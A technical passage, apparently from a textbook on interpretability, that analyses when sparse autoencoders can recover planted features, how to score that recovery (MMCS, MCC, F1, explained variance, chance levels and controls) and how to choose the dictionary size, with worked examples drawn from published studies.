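Ali's objection holds for the first data set, whose vectors lie on four diagonal rays. Nothing about them identifies the planted axes. The objection is too strong for the second data set, whose vectors fill a square with sides parallel to the planted axes, as a scatter plot would show. The horizontal and vertical coordinates are also independent, while the diagonal ones are not, so a method that looks for independent components could find the planted axes. Lawrence's point about principal components fails for both data sets,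 because each has the same variance in every direction. The preference for the diagonals comes from the L1 penalty.

### The L1 cost of each dictionary

For the first data set, Lawrence directly compared the total activation under the two dictionaries. When two features fire at strength $A$, the total is $2A$ with the planted dictionary and $\sqrt{2}A$ with the diagonal dictionary.

This calculation can be extended to the other two data sets, though neither the post nor its comments do so. The extension assumes that the planted directions have unit length and are exactly perpendicular or opposite, that the SAE has four latents with unit-length decoder columns, and that it reconstructs every vector perfectly. Both dictionaries allow perfect reconstruction with encoder rows equal to the decoder columns and no biases, so their losses differ only in the L1 penalty.

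Let the strengths $a$ and $b$ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The planted dictionary costs $a + b$, with a mean of 1. The diagonal dictionary costs

$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}} + \frac{|a-b|}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}\,\max(a,b),$$

with a mean of $\sqrt{2} \times 2/3$, or 0.94. A single feature of strength $a$ costs $a$ in the planted dictionary and $\sqrt{2}a$ in the diagonal one.

| Vectors | Mean cost, planted | Mean cost, diagonal |
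|---|---|---|
| Pairs, equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Pairs, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Single features | 0.50 | 0.71 |

If a share $q$ of the vectors are pairs with independent strengths, the loss is $0.5 + 0.5q$ for the planted dictionary and about $0.71 + 0.24q$ for the diagonal one. The diagonal dictionary has the lower loss only when $q$ exceeds about 0.78. In the third data set $q$ is 0.25, and the losses are 0.63 for the planted dictionary and 0.77 for the diagonal one. An SAE that learns the diagonals there has failed to minimise its loss, so the optimisation is at fault, not the objective.

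Optimisation probably affected the other results too. Till pointed out in the comments that few SAEs trained on the first data set came close to the diagonals, which should have been optimal, and suspected that the tiny number of dimensions trapped them in local minima. Anders and colleagues also found cleaner diagonals in the second data set than in the first, which the loss alone would not explain, since the diagonals reduce it by 6 per cent in the second and 29 per cent in the first.

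### What the theorems require

The clearest case of data that do not determine the dictionary is when two features always fire together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two such features without further assumptions. The uniqueness theorem in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* shows why it helps if features sometimes fire separately. If two features fire independently, each in 10 per cent of vectors, a mixture of their coefficients is nonzero in about 19 per cent of vectors, so mixing makes the code less sparse. If they always fire together, the mixture is nonzero in only 10 per cent, so mixing does not reduce sparsity.

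That theorem covers dictionaries with as many directions as dimensions, $n$, and independent coefficients that are equally likely to be positive or negative. If the coefficients are sparse enough and the number of vectors is proportional to $n \log n$, then very likely only one dictionary can reproduce the vectors with coefficients as sparse as the planted ones, apart from the order and scale of its directions. An older condition required $k+1$ vectors for every possible set of $k$ active features. With 50 features and three active at a time, that is 78,400 vectors, while the K-SVD test used 1,500.

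Gribonval and Schnass asked whether small changes to the planted dictionary raise the L1 cost. Take two perpendicular features and tilt the first direction slightly towards the second:

$$c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 = c_1(d_1 + \epsilon d_2) + (c_2 - \epsilon c_1)d_2$$

When feature 1 fires alone, the second coefficient changes from zero to $-\epsilon c_1$, and the objective rises. When both fire, the objective rises or falls depending on the signs, and these changes cancel on average if the signs are random. So the vectors in which one feature fires without the other determine the planted directions.

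For Bernoulli-Gaussian data with many vectors, the theorem of Gribonval and Schnass requires the overlap to be less than $1 - p$, where $p$ is the firing probability. The overlap is the square root of the sum of squared cosines between one direction and all the others. In the first two data sets of Anders and colleagues, neither coordinate of the hidden vectors is ever zero, so $p$ is effectively 1 and the condition cannot hold.

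A local minimum is not always the best solution. If 90 per cent of the vectors in the four-feature experiment were pairs with independent strengths, the remaining single firings would still make the planted dictionary a local minimum, but the diagonal dictionary would have a lower loss (0.92 against 0.95).

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives a similar condition for the non-negative coefficients that SAEs use, without assuming how the data arose. Features easily meet the condition if, whenever one is off, the others still cover their full range. A feature that fires only when another does fails the condition, which helps explain feature absorption. Dorrell also shows that with enough latents, the best L1 dictionary gives each ray of data its own latent. A 30-latent dictionary trained on cross-shaped data in two dimensions used only four latents, one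 for each arm. The first data set of Anders and colleagues is also a cross, with its arms on the diagonals, so training a wider SAE would not have favored the planted features.

Even when the dictionary is known, a vector may have several equally sparse codes. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical condition for uniqueness, which uses the spark, the smallest number of directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark exceeds $2m$, no vector has two different codes with at most $m$ active features. Computing the spark is NP-hard in general, but random directions in $D$ dimensions have a spark of $D+1$ with probability 1. In the 768 dimensions of SynthSAEBench, codes are therefore unique up to 384 active features, far above the true L0 of 34. An SAE's simple encoder may still fail to find the unique code.

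*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives conditions under which two separately trained SAEs must reach nearly the same dictionary and codes. Reconstruction error must be low, no two latents may always fire together, no latent may occur in only one firing pattern, activation strengths must vary, and the directions of latents that fire together must not overlap much. Nelson et al. tested SAEs with 4,096 latents on 4,096 planted directions whose coefficients could be positive or negative. After matching, dictionaries from different TopK runs had a mean cosine similarity of 0.61, compared with 0.94 for a variant that allows negative activations. TopK needs two latents to represent a feature with both signs, so it had half the latents it needed. The experimenter should therefore check that the signs of the planted coefficients suit the method.

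### When a standard SAE can recover everything

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, conclude that SAEs generally cannot fully recover all planted features unless the features are so sparse that almost every active vector contains just one. They analyse an SAE that has no biases or L1 penalty and uses the same weights in its encoder and decoder. In one example, the three features of the triangle from the start of this subject are active at strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but an encoder made of the planted directions returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

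Part of that error is unavoidable because the same vector equals $0.4d_1 + 0.2d_2$, and no method could determine which combination the experimenter used. The rest comes from the encoder, which did not find the sparser combination either. In a synthetic test with 200 features in 20 dimensions, Cui and colleagues found that each latent responded to fewer planted features as the features became sparser.

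Their recovery theorem for extreme sparsity assumes that no two planted directions have a positive cosine. At most $2D$ directions in $D$ dimensions can satisfy this, so the limit in their test would be 40, but they planted 200. Their claim that the solution is unique also fails for a ReLU SAE in the arrangement of Anders and colleagues. Without a sparsity penalty, two perpendicular directions and their opposites reconstruct every vector in the plane exactly, however they are rotated, so sparse data alone do not determine the planted directions.

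Tang and colleagues give an example with four planted features in which the reconstruction loss is close to zero although the learned directions match none of them. They also show how training can get stuck even when the planted dictionary is a better solution. This can happen with two perpendicular features that never fire together and an SAE that allows one active latent. If latent 1 has encoder weights (1, 1) and decoder direction (0.5, 0.5), and latent 2 is dead, the SAE returns (0.5, 0.5) whichever feature fires at strength 1, with a squared error of 0.5. The planted dictionary would have no error, but no small change to the weights lowers the loss. Latent 1 is already the best compromise between the features, and latent 2 receives no gradient because it never fires.

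Tang and colleagues call such a solution a spurious partial minimum, meaning that changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not lower the loss as long as each latent keeps responding to the same features. They prove that, for sparse data, every division of the features among latents has such a minimum if an encoder can produce that division and it gives some latent two or more features. Restarting dead latents in new directions can help the SAE escape. When they did this on activations from the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the final loss was lower.

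### Checks before training

The first check is to count, for every pair of features, how often each fires without the other. Any method is likely to merge a pair with few or no separate firings. In larger data sets, vectors with only one active feature are too rare to use for this check. In the constant version of the *Sanity Checks* data, with a true L0 of 20, only about four vectors in 100 million contain exactly one feature. Pairwise counts are much more informative because, in a million vectors, each feature fires about 6,250 times, and only about 39 of those firings coincide with any particular other feature.

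Pairwise counts can miss dependencies among larger groups of features, so the experimenter should also compute the rank of the coefficient matrix, which has one row per vector and one column per feature. If the rank is below the number of features, there are weights $\alpha_i$, not all zero, for which $\sum_i \alpha_i c_i = 0$ in every vector. Replacing each $d_i$ with $d_i + \alpha_i v$ then leaves the data unchanged for any vector $v$. In the equal-strength data of Anders and colleagues, the two $x$ coefficients always have the same sum as the two $y$ coefficients, so the rank is 3 instead of 4. Adding (0, 1) to both $x$ directions and subtracting it from both $y$ directions gives (1, 1), (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (0, −2), which generate the same vectors.

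Repeating the calculation with every nonzero coefficient replaced by 1 gives the rank of the co-firing patterns. When the strengths become independent, this rank stays at 3, while the rank of the coefficients rises to 4. Only variation in strength then distinguishes the planted dictionary from alternatives, and an L1 penalty may favour one of those alternatives. Adding vectors that each contain a single feature raises both ranks to 4.

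The last check is to calculate the training loss of an SAE whose decoder columns are the planted directions. Its encoder should be trained with the decoder frozen, because copying the planted directions into the encoder lets interference through and raises the loss above what the planted dictionary can achieve. This loss is the benchmark for an SAE trained in the usual way. If the trained SAE misses the planted features but has a lower loss, the planted dictionary is not the best solution under the objective, and the experimenter should change the data or the objective. If its loss is higher, training has stopped at a worse solution, and a new seed, a different learning rate or restarted latents may help.

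## Scoring recovery

After training, the experimenter has $N$ planted directions and $L$ learned ones and needs to measure how well they agree. Some scores compare the directions, some compare when latents and features fire, and some use only the reconstruction. Any of them can be high for a dictionary that has missed most of the planted features, so a test needs several.

A small example shows how far the scores can differ. Plant three perpendicular features in three dimensions, $d_1 = (1,0,0)$, $d_2 = (0,1,0)$ and $d_3 = (0,0,1)$, each firing independently in 10 per cent of vectors at strength 1. Suppose an SAE has three latents with these decoder directions:

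$$w_1 = (1,\,0,\,0), \qquad w_2 = (0,\,0.87,\,0.5), \qquad w_3 = (0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$$

Latents 1 and 2 have encoder weights equal to their decoder directions and no bias. Latent 3 has a large negative bias and never fires. The SAE has therefore found feature 1, merged features 2 and 3 into one latent, and wasted the third latent. The cosines are:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 (dead) |
|---|---|---|---|
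| Feature 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

### Comparing directions

Conjecture scored its 2022 test by the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). With decoder directions $w_j$ scaled to unit length, it is

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \; d_i \cdot w_j.$$

Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) can be computed in two directions. Planted-to-learned MMCS is the cosine similarity between each planted feature and its nearest latent, averaged over the planted features. It measures how much of the planted dictionary the SAE found. Learned-to-planted MMCS instead compares each latent with its nearest planted feature and averages over the latents, which measures how much of the learned dictionary corresponds to planted features.

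The experimenter can also count the planted features whose best cosine exceeds a threshold, instead of averaging the cosines. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses a threshold of 0.8, and *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) uses 0.90. Neither threshold is very strict. A latent that combines two perpendicular features with weights of 0.9 and 0.44 has a cosine of about 0.9 with the first, even though it contains about half as much of the second feature as of the first.

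The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) allows each latent to match only one planted feature. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define it as

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)} \; \max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} |d_i \cdot w_j|,$$

where $M$ is a one-to-one pairing of features and latents. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total. One-to-one pairing may make little difference to the average. When *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared SAEs trained on a real model with different seeds, the paired and unpaired averages followed very similar trends, with the unpaired one slightly higher.

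Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add uniqueness, a metric that detects when several latents match the same feature. Each latent is matched to the planted feature with the highest absolute cosine, and uniqueness is the number of different features matched, divided by $L$.

### Comparing firings and reconstructions

None of these scores uses the encoder, so they cannot show whether a latent fires at the right time. To measure this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat each latent as a detector of its best-matching planted feature. Precision ($P$) is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature is active, and recall ($R$) is the share of the feature's firings in which the latent fires. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either is low. They average each score over all latents.

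Accuracy would be a poor substitute for F1, because a latent that never fires has 99 per cent accuracy on a feature that fires in 1 per cent of vectors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained supervised classifiers to detect features in their benchmark data, and the mean accuracy was 0.9998 but the mean F1 was only 0.974.

F1 counts a firing as correct whatever its strength. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) also applies the MCC to activations. It uses the Pearson correlation between a feature's coefficient and a latent's activation across many vectors, so errors in strength lower the score too. The paper's formula also uses Pearson correlations for dictionary directions, but cosine similarity is safer there because Pearson correlation subtracts each vector's mean entry first. After that subtraction, any two-dimensional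 vectors whose entries are unequal correlate at exactly +1 or −1, whatever the angle between the original vectors.

Explained variance measures the reconstruction:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|^2}$$

It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for one no better than always returning the mean, and negative for anything worse.

The dead latent count is the number of latents that never fire in an evaluation sample, so it depends on the sample's size. A perfect latent for a feature that fires once in 300,000 vectors has a 72 per cent chance of looking dead in a sample of 100,000, and a 4 per cent chance in a sample of a million.

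For the three-latent example, the scores are:

| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| MMCS, planted to learned | (1 + 0.87 + 0.50) / 3 | 0.79 |
| MMCS, learned to planted | (1 + 0.87 + 0.80) / 3 | 0.89 |
| Share of features above 0.8 | features 1 and 2 | 0.67 |
| Share of features above 0.9 | feature 1 | 0.33 |
| MCC | (1 + 0.60 + 0.50) / 3 | 0.70 |
| Uniqueness | 2 different features / 3 latents | 0.67 |
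| Mean precision | (1 + 0.53 + 0) / 3 | 0.51 |
| Mean recall | (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 | 0.67 |
| Mean F1 | (1 + 0.69 + 0) / 3 | 0.56 |
| Explained variance | 1 − 0.091 / 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Dead latents | latent 3 | 1 of 3 |

Latent 2 fires whenever feature 2 or feature 3 is active, which happens in 19 per cent of vectors. Its match, feature 2, is active in 10 per cent, so the latent's precision is 0.53. The dead latent counts as zero for all three firing scores.

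The MCC pairs latent 2 with feature 3 and the dead latent with feature 2. Pairing latent 2 with feature 2 would be more natural, but it would leave the dead latent with a cosine of zero and lower the total from 2.10 to 1.87. The pairing that maximises the total therefore does not always reflect what each latent represents.

### High scores for bad dictionaries

Suppose an experimenter plants two perpendicular features and the SAE has a single latent, equal to the first feature. The MCC is 1.0, because the formula divides by the smaller of $L$ and $N$, which is 1. Planted-to-learned MMCS is 0.5, which correctly reflects that half the features are missing.

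This matters for any SAE narrower than the planted dictionary. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) builds a "perfect oracle" for SynthSAEBench from the 4,096 most frequent planted features. The oracle's MCC is 1.0 although the other 12,288 features have no latent, while its planted-to-learned MMCS would be about 0.35. Deleting latents can also raise the MCC. Removing the dead latent from the three-latent example does not change the SAE's output, but it raises the MCC from 0.70 to 0.93. Dividing by $N$ instead would give 0.62 after the removal.

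Averages can also hide whether the SAE found any feature. If two latents point along the diagonals between two perpendicular features, as in the composed-features experiment, every absolute cosine is 0.71, so both versions of the MMCS and the MCC are also 0.71, although the SAE has found neither feature. A dictionary that matches 71 of 100 features exactly and is perpendicular to the rest has the same planted-to-learned MMCS. The two cases differ in the share of features above 0.8, which is 0 per cent in the first and 71 per cent in the second.

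Adding latents to a dictionary never lowers planted-to-learned MMCS, even if they are random. Conjecture noted that the metric excludes every latent that is not the nearest match to some planted feature, which makes it usable for dictionaries of any size. Learned-to-planted MMCS has the opposite weakness, since ten copies of one planted feature score a perfect 1.0 even though their uniqueness is 0.1.

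Scores based on direction can also disagree with scores based on firing. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five kinds at L0 levels from 15 to 45. As L0 rose, F1 fell for four kinds and peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30 for the fifth, the Matryoshka SAEs. MCC stayed level or rose slightly. When more latents are active, more of them fire without their matching feature, which lowers precision but doesn't directly affect the decoder directions.

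Explained variance gives most weight to features that fire often. In the variable version of the *Sanity Checks* data, where firing rates differ by a factor of about 20,000, all four kinds of SAE reached an explained variance of about 0.71. At the 0.8 threshold, TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all from among the most frequent. An SAE can explain most of the variance with very few features partly because the most frequent 9 per cent account for about 59 per cent of all firings. Recovery should therefore be reported by frequency as well as overall.

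Frequency is only part of the explanation, however. In the constant version, where every feature fires equally often, BatchTopK still had only 3 of the 3,200 features above the threshold, while explaining about 67 per cent of the variance.

### Chance levels

A random dictionary also has nearest neighbours, and in few dimensions they can be very near. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the exact distribution for random directions. Adapted to one planted feature and $L$ random latents, it is

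$$P\left(\max_j |d \cdot w_j| \le x\right) = \left[F_D(x^2)\right]^L,$$

where $F_D$ is the cumulative distribution function of a Beta distribution with parameters $1/2$ and $(D-1)/2$. The average best cosine for several published set-ups works out as follows:

| Dimensions | Random latents | Signed cosine | Absolute cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (SynthSAEBench) | 4,096 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 100 (*Sanity Checks*) | 3,200 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
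| 8 (Song and colleagues) | 16 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 2 (composed-features experiment) | 4 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

In two dimensions, four random latents have a slightly higher average signed cosine score than the composed latents, which score 0.71. With a hundred random latents, the average is 0.999. Cosine scores from two-dimensional tests therefore mean little without a plot of the directions.

Song and colleagues planted 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active in each vector, and reported an MCC of 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for a standard SAE. Random directions would average 0.68 without the one-to-one restriction and somewhat less with it. The TopK result is far above chance, but the standard SAE may have recovered almost nothing.

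Thresholds reduce the problem of chance matches only if there are enough dimensions. In 100 dimensions, a random latent has practically no chance of a cosine above 0.8 with a planted feature. But with 128 random latents in 8 dimensions, about 11 per cent of planted features have an absolute cosine above 0.9 with at least one latent, and about 71 per cent have one above 0.8.

Uniqueness also has a high chance level. If each latent's nearest planted feature is effectively a random draw, a dictionary with as many latents as planted features scores about 0.63, and one with 4,096 latents scores about 0.88 against 16,384 planted features. Firing scores have much lower chance levels. A latent that fires at random in 1 per cent of vectors has an expected precision and recall of about 0.01 for a feature that fires equally often.

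### Controls

The simplest way to find the chance level is to score an untrained SAE of the same size. Chanin used this control and three others to audit benchmarks for real-model SAEs, and all four are useful in a recovery test:

- **Random weights.** This SAE gives the chance level of every score based on direction.
- **Random weights with matched L0.** Here the experimenter tunes the threshold until the random SAE has as many active latents as the trained one. This gives a fair chance level for the firing scores.
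- **A shuffled decoder.** The experimenter takes a trained SAE and exchanges the decoder directions among its latents. The MMCS, MCC and uniqueness do not change at all, because the set of directions is the same. The reconstruction and the firing scores should collapse.
- **A perfect oracle.** Its decoder consists of planted directions and its activations are the true coefficients. If the SAE is narrower than the planted dictionary, the oracle gives the explained variance of an SAE that represents its share of the features exactly and ignores the rest.

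No real encoder is likely to match the oracle's activations. A more realistic ceiling comes from the SAE described earlier, which has its decoder frozen at the planted directions and only its encoder trained.

### A causal audit of matched features

In July 2026, Bal tested whether latents that match planted features by cosine similarity also respond to them. The data came from a toy network like that of Elhage and colleagues, with 32 features and 8 hidden dimensions. Each feature was off 95 per cent of the time and was 10 per cent less important than the one before. The network represented only the 22 most important features.

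Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the hidden vectors and chose two TopK models for the audit. The good model, with $k = 4$, matched all 22 features at an absolute cosine of at least 0.90. The deliberately weak model, with $k = 13$, matched 11% of them. Both results are averages over three seeds.

For each of the 22 features, Bal took the latent with the highest absolute cosine and made two interventions:

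1. **Ablation.** Present the feature alone, set the latent's activation to zero, and pass the changed reconstruction through the toy network's output layer. Then compare the drop in that feature's output with the average change in the other outputs.
2. **Steering.** Start with the feature off, force the latent to a fixed value, and measure how much the feature's output rises.

Bal called a match causally inert if the latent never fired in 500 samples containing the feature alone. Ablating such a latent has no effect, because its activation is already zero. Bal later repeated the training and audit with a fully deterministic program:

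| | Good SAE ($k = 4$) | Weak SAE ($k = 13$) |
|---|---|---|
| First run: inert best matches | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| First run: inert matches above 0.90 | 2 | 1 |
| Second run: features above 0.90 | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Second run: inert matches above 0.90 | 2 | 3 |

The abstract reports that up to 77 per cent of features passing the 0.90 threshold are inert. That figure comes from the first run, where 17 of the 22 best matches were inert, but the 22 include matches that did not pass the threshold. Only one of the 17 inert matches passed, with a cosine of 0.92, and the threshold correctly excluded the other 16.

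The 77 per cent is also hard to generalise because of the weak SAE. Its share of matched features, 0.11, is exactly what 128 random directions in 8 dimensions would produce. It had 13 active latents per vector, more than the 8 dimensions, although only about one of the 22 represented features was active on average. With so many latents, it could reconstruct the data well without the planted directions, and its reconstruction loss was about 34 times lower than the good SAE's.

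The second run is also hard to compare with the first. Bal attributes the changed counts to the deterministic program converging on different weights. But the rise from 0.11 to 0.82 (18 of 22) is far larger than the standard deviation of 0.06 across the original seeds, so the second "weak" SAE was evidently much better than the first.

The two inert matches in the good SAE are stronger evidence. They arose because the toy network had placed some features in opposite directions. Features 1 and 8 had a cosine of −0.9998, and one latent was the best match for both. It fired every time feature 1 was present and never for feature 8, because latent activations cannot be negative. Feature 8 still scored 0.9997 because the absolute cosine ignores sign. Opposite pairs like this account for every inert match in the second run, apart from one borderline feature in the weak SAE that appeared only on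 a Windows computer.

Steering still worked on these features. When Bal forced the shared latent to a negative value, the output for feature 8 rose 310 times as much as the other outputs changed on average. The latent's direction was therefore correct up to its sign, but the SAE's encoder could never use it for feature 8.

Matching by signed cosine would have rejected these matches. It might also have identified a different latent for feature 8, since the audit tested only the best absolute match and a dictionary of 128 latents could represent both directions. The problem is specific to data with opposite features, and among random directions in hundreds of dimensions, no two planted features are close to opposite. Bal's evidence is also limited, because the second run used only one seed per SAE and every feature was tested only in isolation. An audit of a published SAE for the language model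 GPT-2 small adds little, because only 7 of 83 concepts passed a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those was inert.

The audit does show that a latent can fail to fire even when its cosine is nearly perfect. An experimenter with planted features can check for this without any intervention, because a latent that never fires for its matched feature has zero recall.

### What to report

Whenever the planted coefficients are non-negative, the experimenter should use signed cosines. Absolute cosines suit only methods and data in which activations can take either sign. A minimum report would then contain:

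- the share of planted features above a cosine of 0.9, overall and by firing frequency, counting only latents that fire;
- MMCS in both directions, with the values for a random dictionary of the same size;
- MCC, with $L$, $N$ and the divisor stated, if the results are to be compared with other papers;
- mean precision and recall as separate numbers, together with F1;
- explained variance and L0, beside those of an SAE with the planted directions frozen in its decoder;
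- the number of dead latents and the size of the sample used to count them.

A histogram of the best cosine similarity for each planted feature is also worth including, because it shows whether an average comes from a few exact matches or many partial ones. Two other scores don't require planted features, so they also work on real models. One is the similarity among an SAE's own decoder directions, which can help in choosing its sparsity. The other is the agreement between dictionaries trained with different seeds.

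## Choosing the dictionary size

The width of an SAE caps the number of planted features it can represent separately. Experimenters know how many features they planted, so they can set the width below, at or above that number. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so researchers have also used planted data to look for signs that an SAE is wide enough.

### Below, at and above the true count

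If three perpendicular features fire independently at strength 1, in 20, 10 and 5 per cent of vectors, an SAE with three latents can give each feature its own latent. An SAE with two latents has the lowest reconstruction error when it leaves out the rarest feature. If the decoder bias supplies that feature's average contribution, the mean squared error is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. The total variance is 0.2975, so the SAE still explains 84 per cent of the variance without one of the three features.

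Mixing two features in one latent would be worse here. Suppose the second latent points at an angle $\theta$ away from feature 2, towards feature 3. The squared error is $\sin^2\theta$ when feature 2 fires alone and $\cos^2\theta$ when feature 3 fires alone. Feature 2 fires about twice as often as feature 3, so the average error is lowest at $\theta = 0$. This holds because the features fire independently; if they are correlated, mixing them can lower the loss.

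In an SAE with four latents, the fourth has no planted feature left to represent. It may die or duplicate another latent. The L1 penalty doesn't discourage duplicates, because a feature firing at strength 1 adds 1 to the L1 norm whether one latent carries it or two identical latents carry 0.5 each. A TopK SAE does discourage them, because each copy uses one of the $k$ latents allowed to fire. The spare latent may also take over some of a feature's firings, which is called feature splitting, or represent a combination of features that often fire together.

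### Conjecture's size sweep

In Conjecture's interim report of December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested a range of dictionary sizes on planted features. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions to serve as the features. Each vector had five active features on average, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Firing rates fell off exponentially across the features, and the firing probabilities were correlated. In reply to a comment, they confirmed that features fire independently once the probabilities are fixed, so two features could fire together more often than chance only if their probabilities rose and fell together from vector to vector.

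The SAE had a ReLU encoder and decoder columns of unit length. With $D$ dimensions and $L$ latents, its loss was

$$\frac{1}{D}\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \frac{\alpha}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} f_j.$$

In the first sweep, the width stayed at 512 and only the penalty coefficient $\alpha$ changed. The planted-to-learned MMCS was high for $\alpha$ between about 0.03 and 0.3 and fell on either side. Below that range, the SAE could reconstruct the data well and still miss the planted features.

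The second sweep varied the width. SAEs with 512 to 4,096 latents, or one to eight times the number of planted features, recovered almost all of the features, although the MMCS declined slowly as the width grew. SAEs with fewer latents than planted features scored lower. The researchers concluded that the method tolerates surplus latents and that an experimenter only needs to make the dictionary large enough, although a larger one takes more computation.

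That conclusion needs qualifying because this MMCS ignores surplus latents. At a width of 4,096, the other 3,584 latents might be dead, duplicated or meaningless without lowering the score. The data also favored wide SAEs. If all 512 features fired equally often, any particular pair would fire together in only about one vector in 10,500, so a latent for a pair would reduce the penalty very little. Composed latents had a much larger advantage in the four-feature experiment described earlier, where every vector contained a pair.

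Commenters thought that planting twice as many features as dimensions made the test too easy. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly*, a project by Pierre Peigné under Sharkey's supervision, planted 256, 512 or 1,024 features in 128 dimensions and always used as many latents as features. In the experiments with 256 and 512 features, Peigné measured how many training steps the SAEs took to reach an MMCS of 0.99, which is close to one-to-one recovery.

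Peigné tried to speed up training by starting the decoder directions at data vectors instead of random orthogonal ones. This raised the initial MMCS from less than 0.30 to above 0.60, but the SAEs then took longer to get from 0.95 to 0.99. Peigné thought this was because SAEs learn rare features last, and these features seldom appear in a sample of data vectors or are hidden behind common ones. Attempts to collect rare features for the starting directions sped up training by about 10 per cent at best, and Peigné warned readers not to rely on the results because they were erratic. If the explanation is right, an SAE whose training stops too early will miss the same features as one that is too narrow, so experimenters should check that recovery has levelled off before concluding that an SAE is too narrow.

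### Why wider dictionaries seemed to need larger penalties

When the Conjecture researchers varied the dictionary width and the penalty $\alpha$ together, the best $\alpha$ rose with the width. On a plot of the two settings, the edge of the good region was diagonal. They took this to mean that the experimenter has to search over both settings at once.

A commenter objected that useless extra latents should not change the point at which the penalty becomes too large, and suspected that the loss was being divided by the number of latents. It was, as the formula above shows. Multiplying that formula by $D$ gives the standard loss from the start of this subject, with

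$$\lambda = \frac{\alpha D}{L}.$$

At a width of 512, $\lambda$ is half of $\alpha$, so the good $\alpha$ range of 0.03 to 0.3 corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 0.015 to 0.15. At a width of 4,096, $\lambda$ is a sixteenth of $\alpha$, so an $\alpha$ of 0.1, which worked well at 512, gives a $\lambda$ of 0.006, which is too small. Matching the good range of $\lambda$ at this width requires an $\alpha$ between 0.24 and 2.4. The smaller $\lambda$ at larger widths probably also explains the slow decline in the size sweep, since adding latents to a fixed dictionary can't lower its MMCS.

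The researchers had averaged over latents to keep the penalty the same size at every width. But dividing by the width weakened the penalty, because the total activation depends mainly on which features are in the vector and does not grow in proportion to the width. Dead latents add nothing to the total, and duplicates only split the activation that one latent would have carried.

*Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* confirmed the explanation by removing the division. The diagonal lines became vertical, and one penalty coefficient worked across a broad range of widths. Before comparing penalty values between papers, it helps to check whether each loss uses a sum or a mean.

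### Guessing the size without the answer

The interim report proposed three ways to find the right dictionary size when the true features are unknown, and tested them first on synthetic data with planted features.

The simplest method was to widen the SAE until latents began to die, since every latent should be useful while features outnumber latents, and some should become redundant after that. Conjecture counted a latent as dead if it had not activated in the last 500 batches, or 128,000 vectors. Dead latents almost never appeared when the SAE had no more latents than there were true features, but they did appear when either the width or the penalty was too large. The largest combination without dead latents was 512 latents at an $\alpha$ of 0.177, which was well inside the good range.

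Later results make dead latents a much less reliable sign that a dictionary is too large. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso planted four features for every latent, but BatchTopK SAEs still had dead latents when L0 was 15, and Matryoshka SAEs had more, even with an extra loss term meant to revive them. Many of these latents did fire, but far too rarely for the counting window, which suggested to them that training had settled in poor local minima. Their L1 SAEs, the kind Conjecture used, didn't have this problem as long as the penalty was phased in gradually. A dictionary can also be too large without having dead latents, because surplus latents that become duplicates stay alive.

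Conjecture's second method was to look for flat stretches in the loss. As the researchers raised $\alpha$, the reconstruction loss stayed roughly constant and then jumped, and the penalty term was also flat for a stretch before it dropped to zero. Recovery was good where the two flat stretches overlapped. An SAE that is too narrow should have no flat stretch, since any extra sparsity damages its reconstruction. To compare widths, the researchers standardised the logarithms of the two losses and added them, but found it hard to read the right width from the result. They dropped the method from their next update, partly because full and partial recovery looked too similar on the plot.

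A simpler sign of the right size is an elbow in the loss, a point beyond which improvement slows sharply. Tristan Hume, who was working on the same problem at Anthropic, commented that they had seen clear elbows with synthetic data but none so far with real data.

The third method compared SAEs of different sizes. For each latent in the smaller SAE, the researchers found the most similar latent in a larger one, then averaged the cosine similarities. They argued that agreement should peak when the smaller SAE has the true number of latents, because there are many incorrect dictionaries but only one correct one.

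A made-up example shows when this works. Suppose there are 100 perpendicular planted features, and the larger SAE in each comparison contains all of them. Suppose also that a latent unrelated to any feature has a maximum cosine similarity of 0.2 with the latents of another SAE.

| Smaller SAE | Planted features found | Agreement with larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 50 latents, each an equal mixture of two features | 0 | 0.71 |
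| 50 latents, the 50 most frequent features | 50 | 1.00 |
| 100 latents, all the features | 100 | 1.00 |
| 200 latents, all the features and 100 unrelated directions | 100 | 0.60 |
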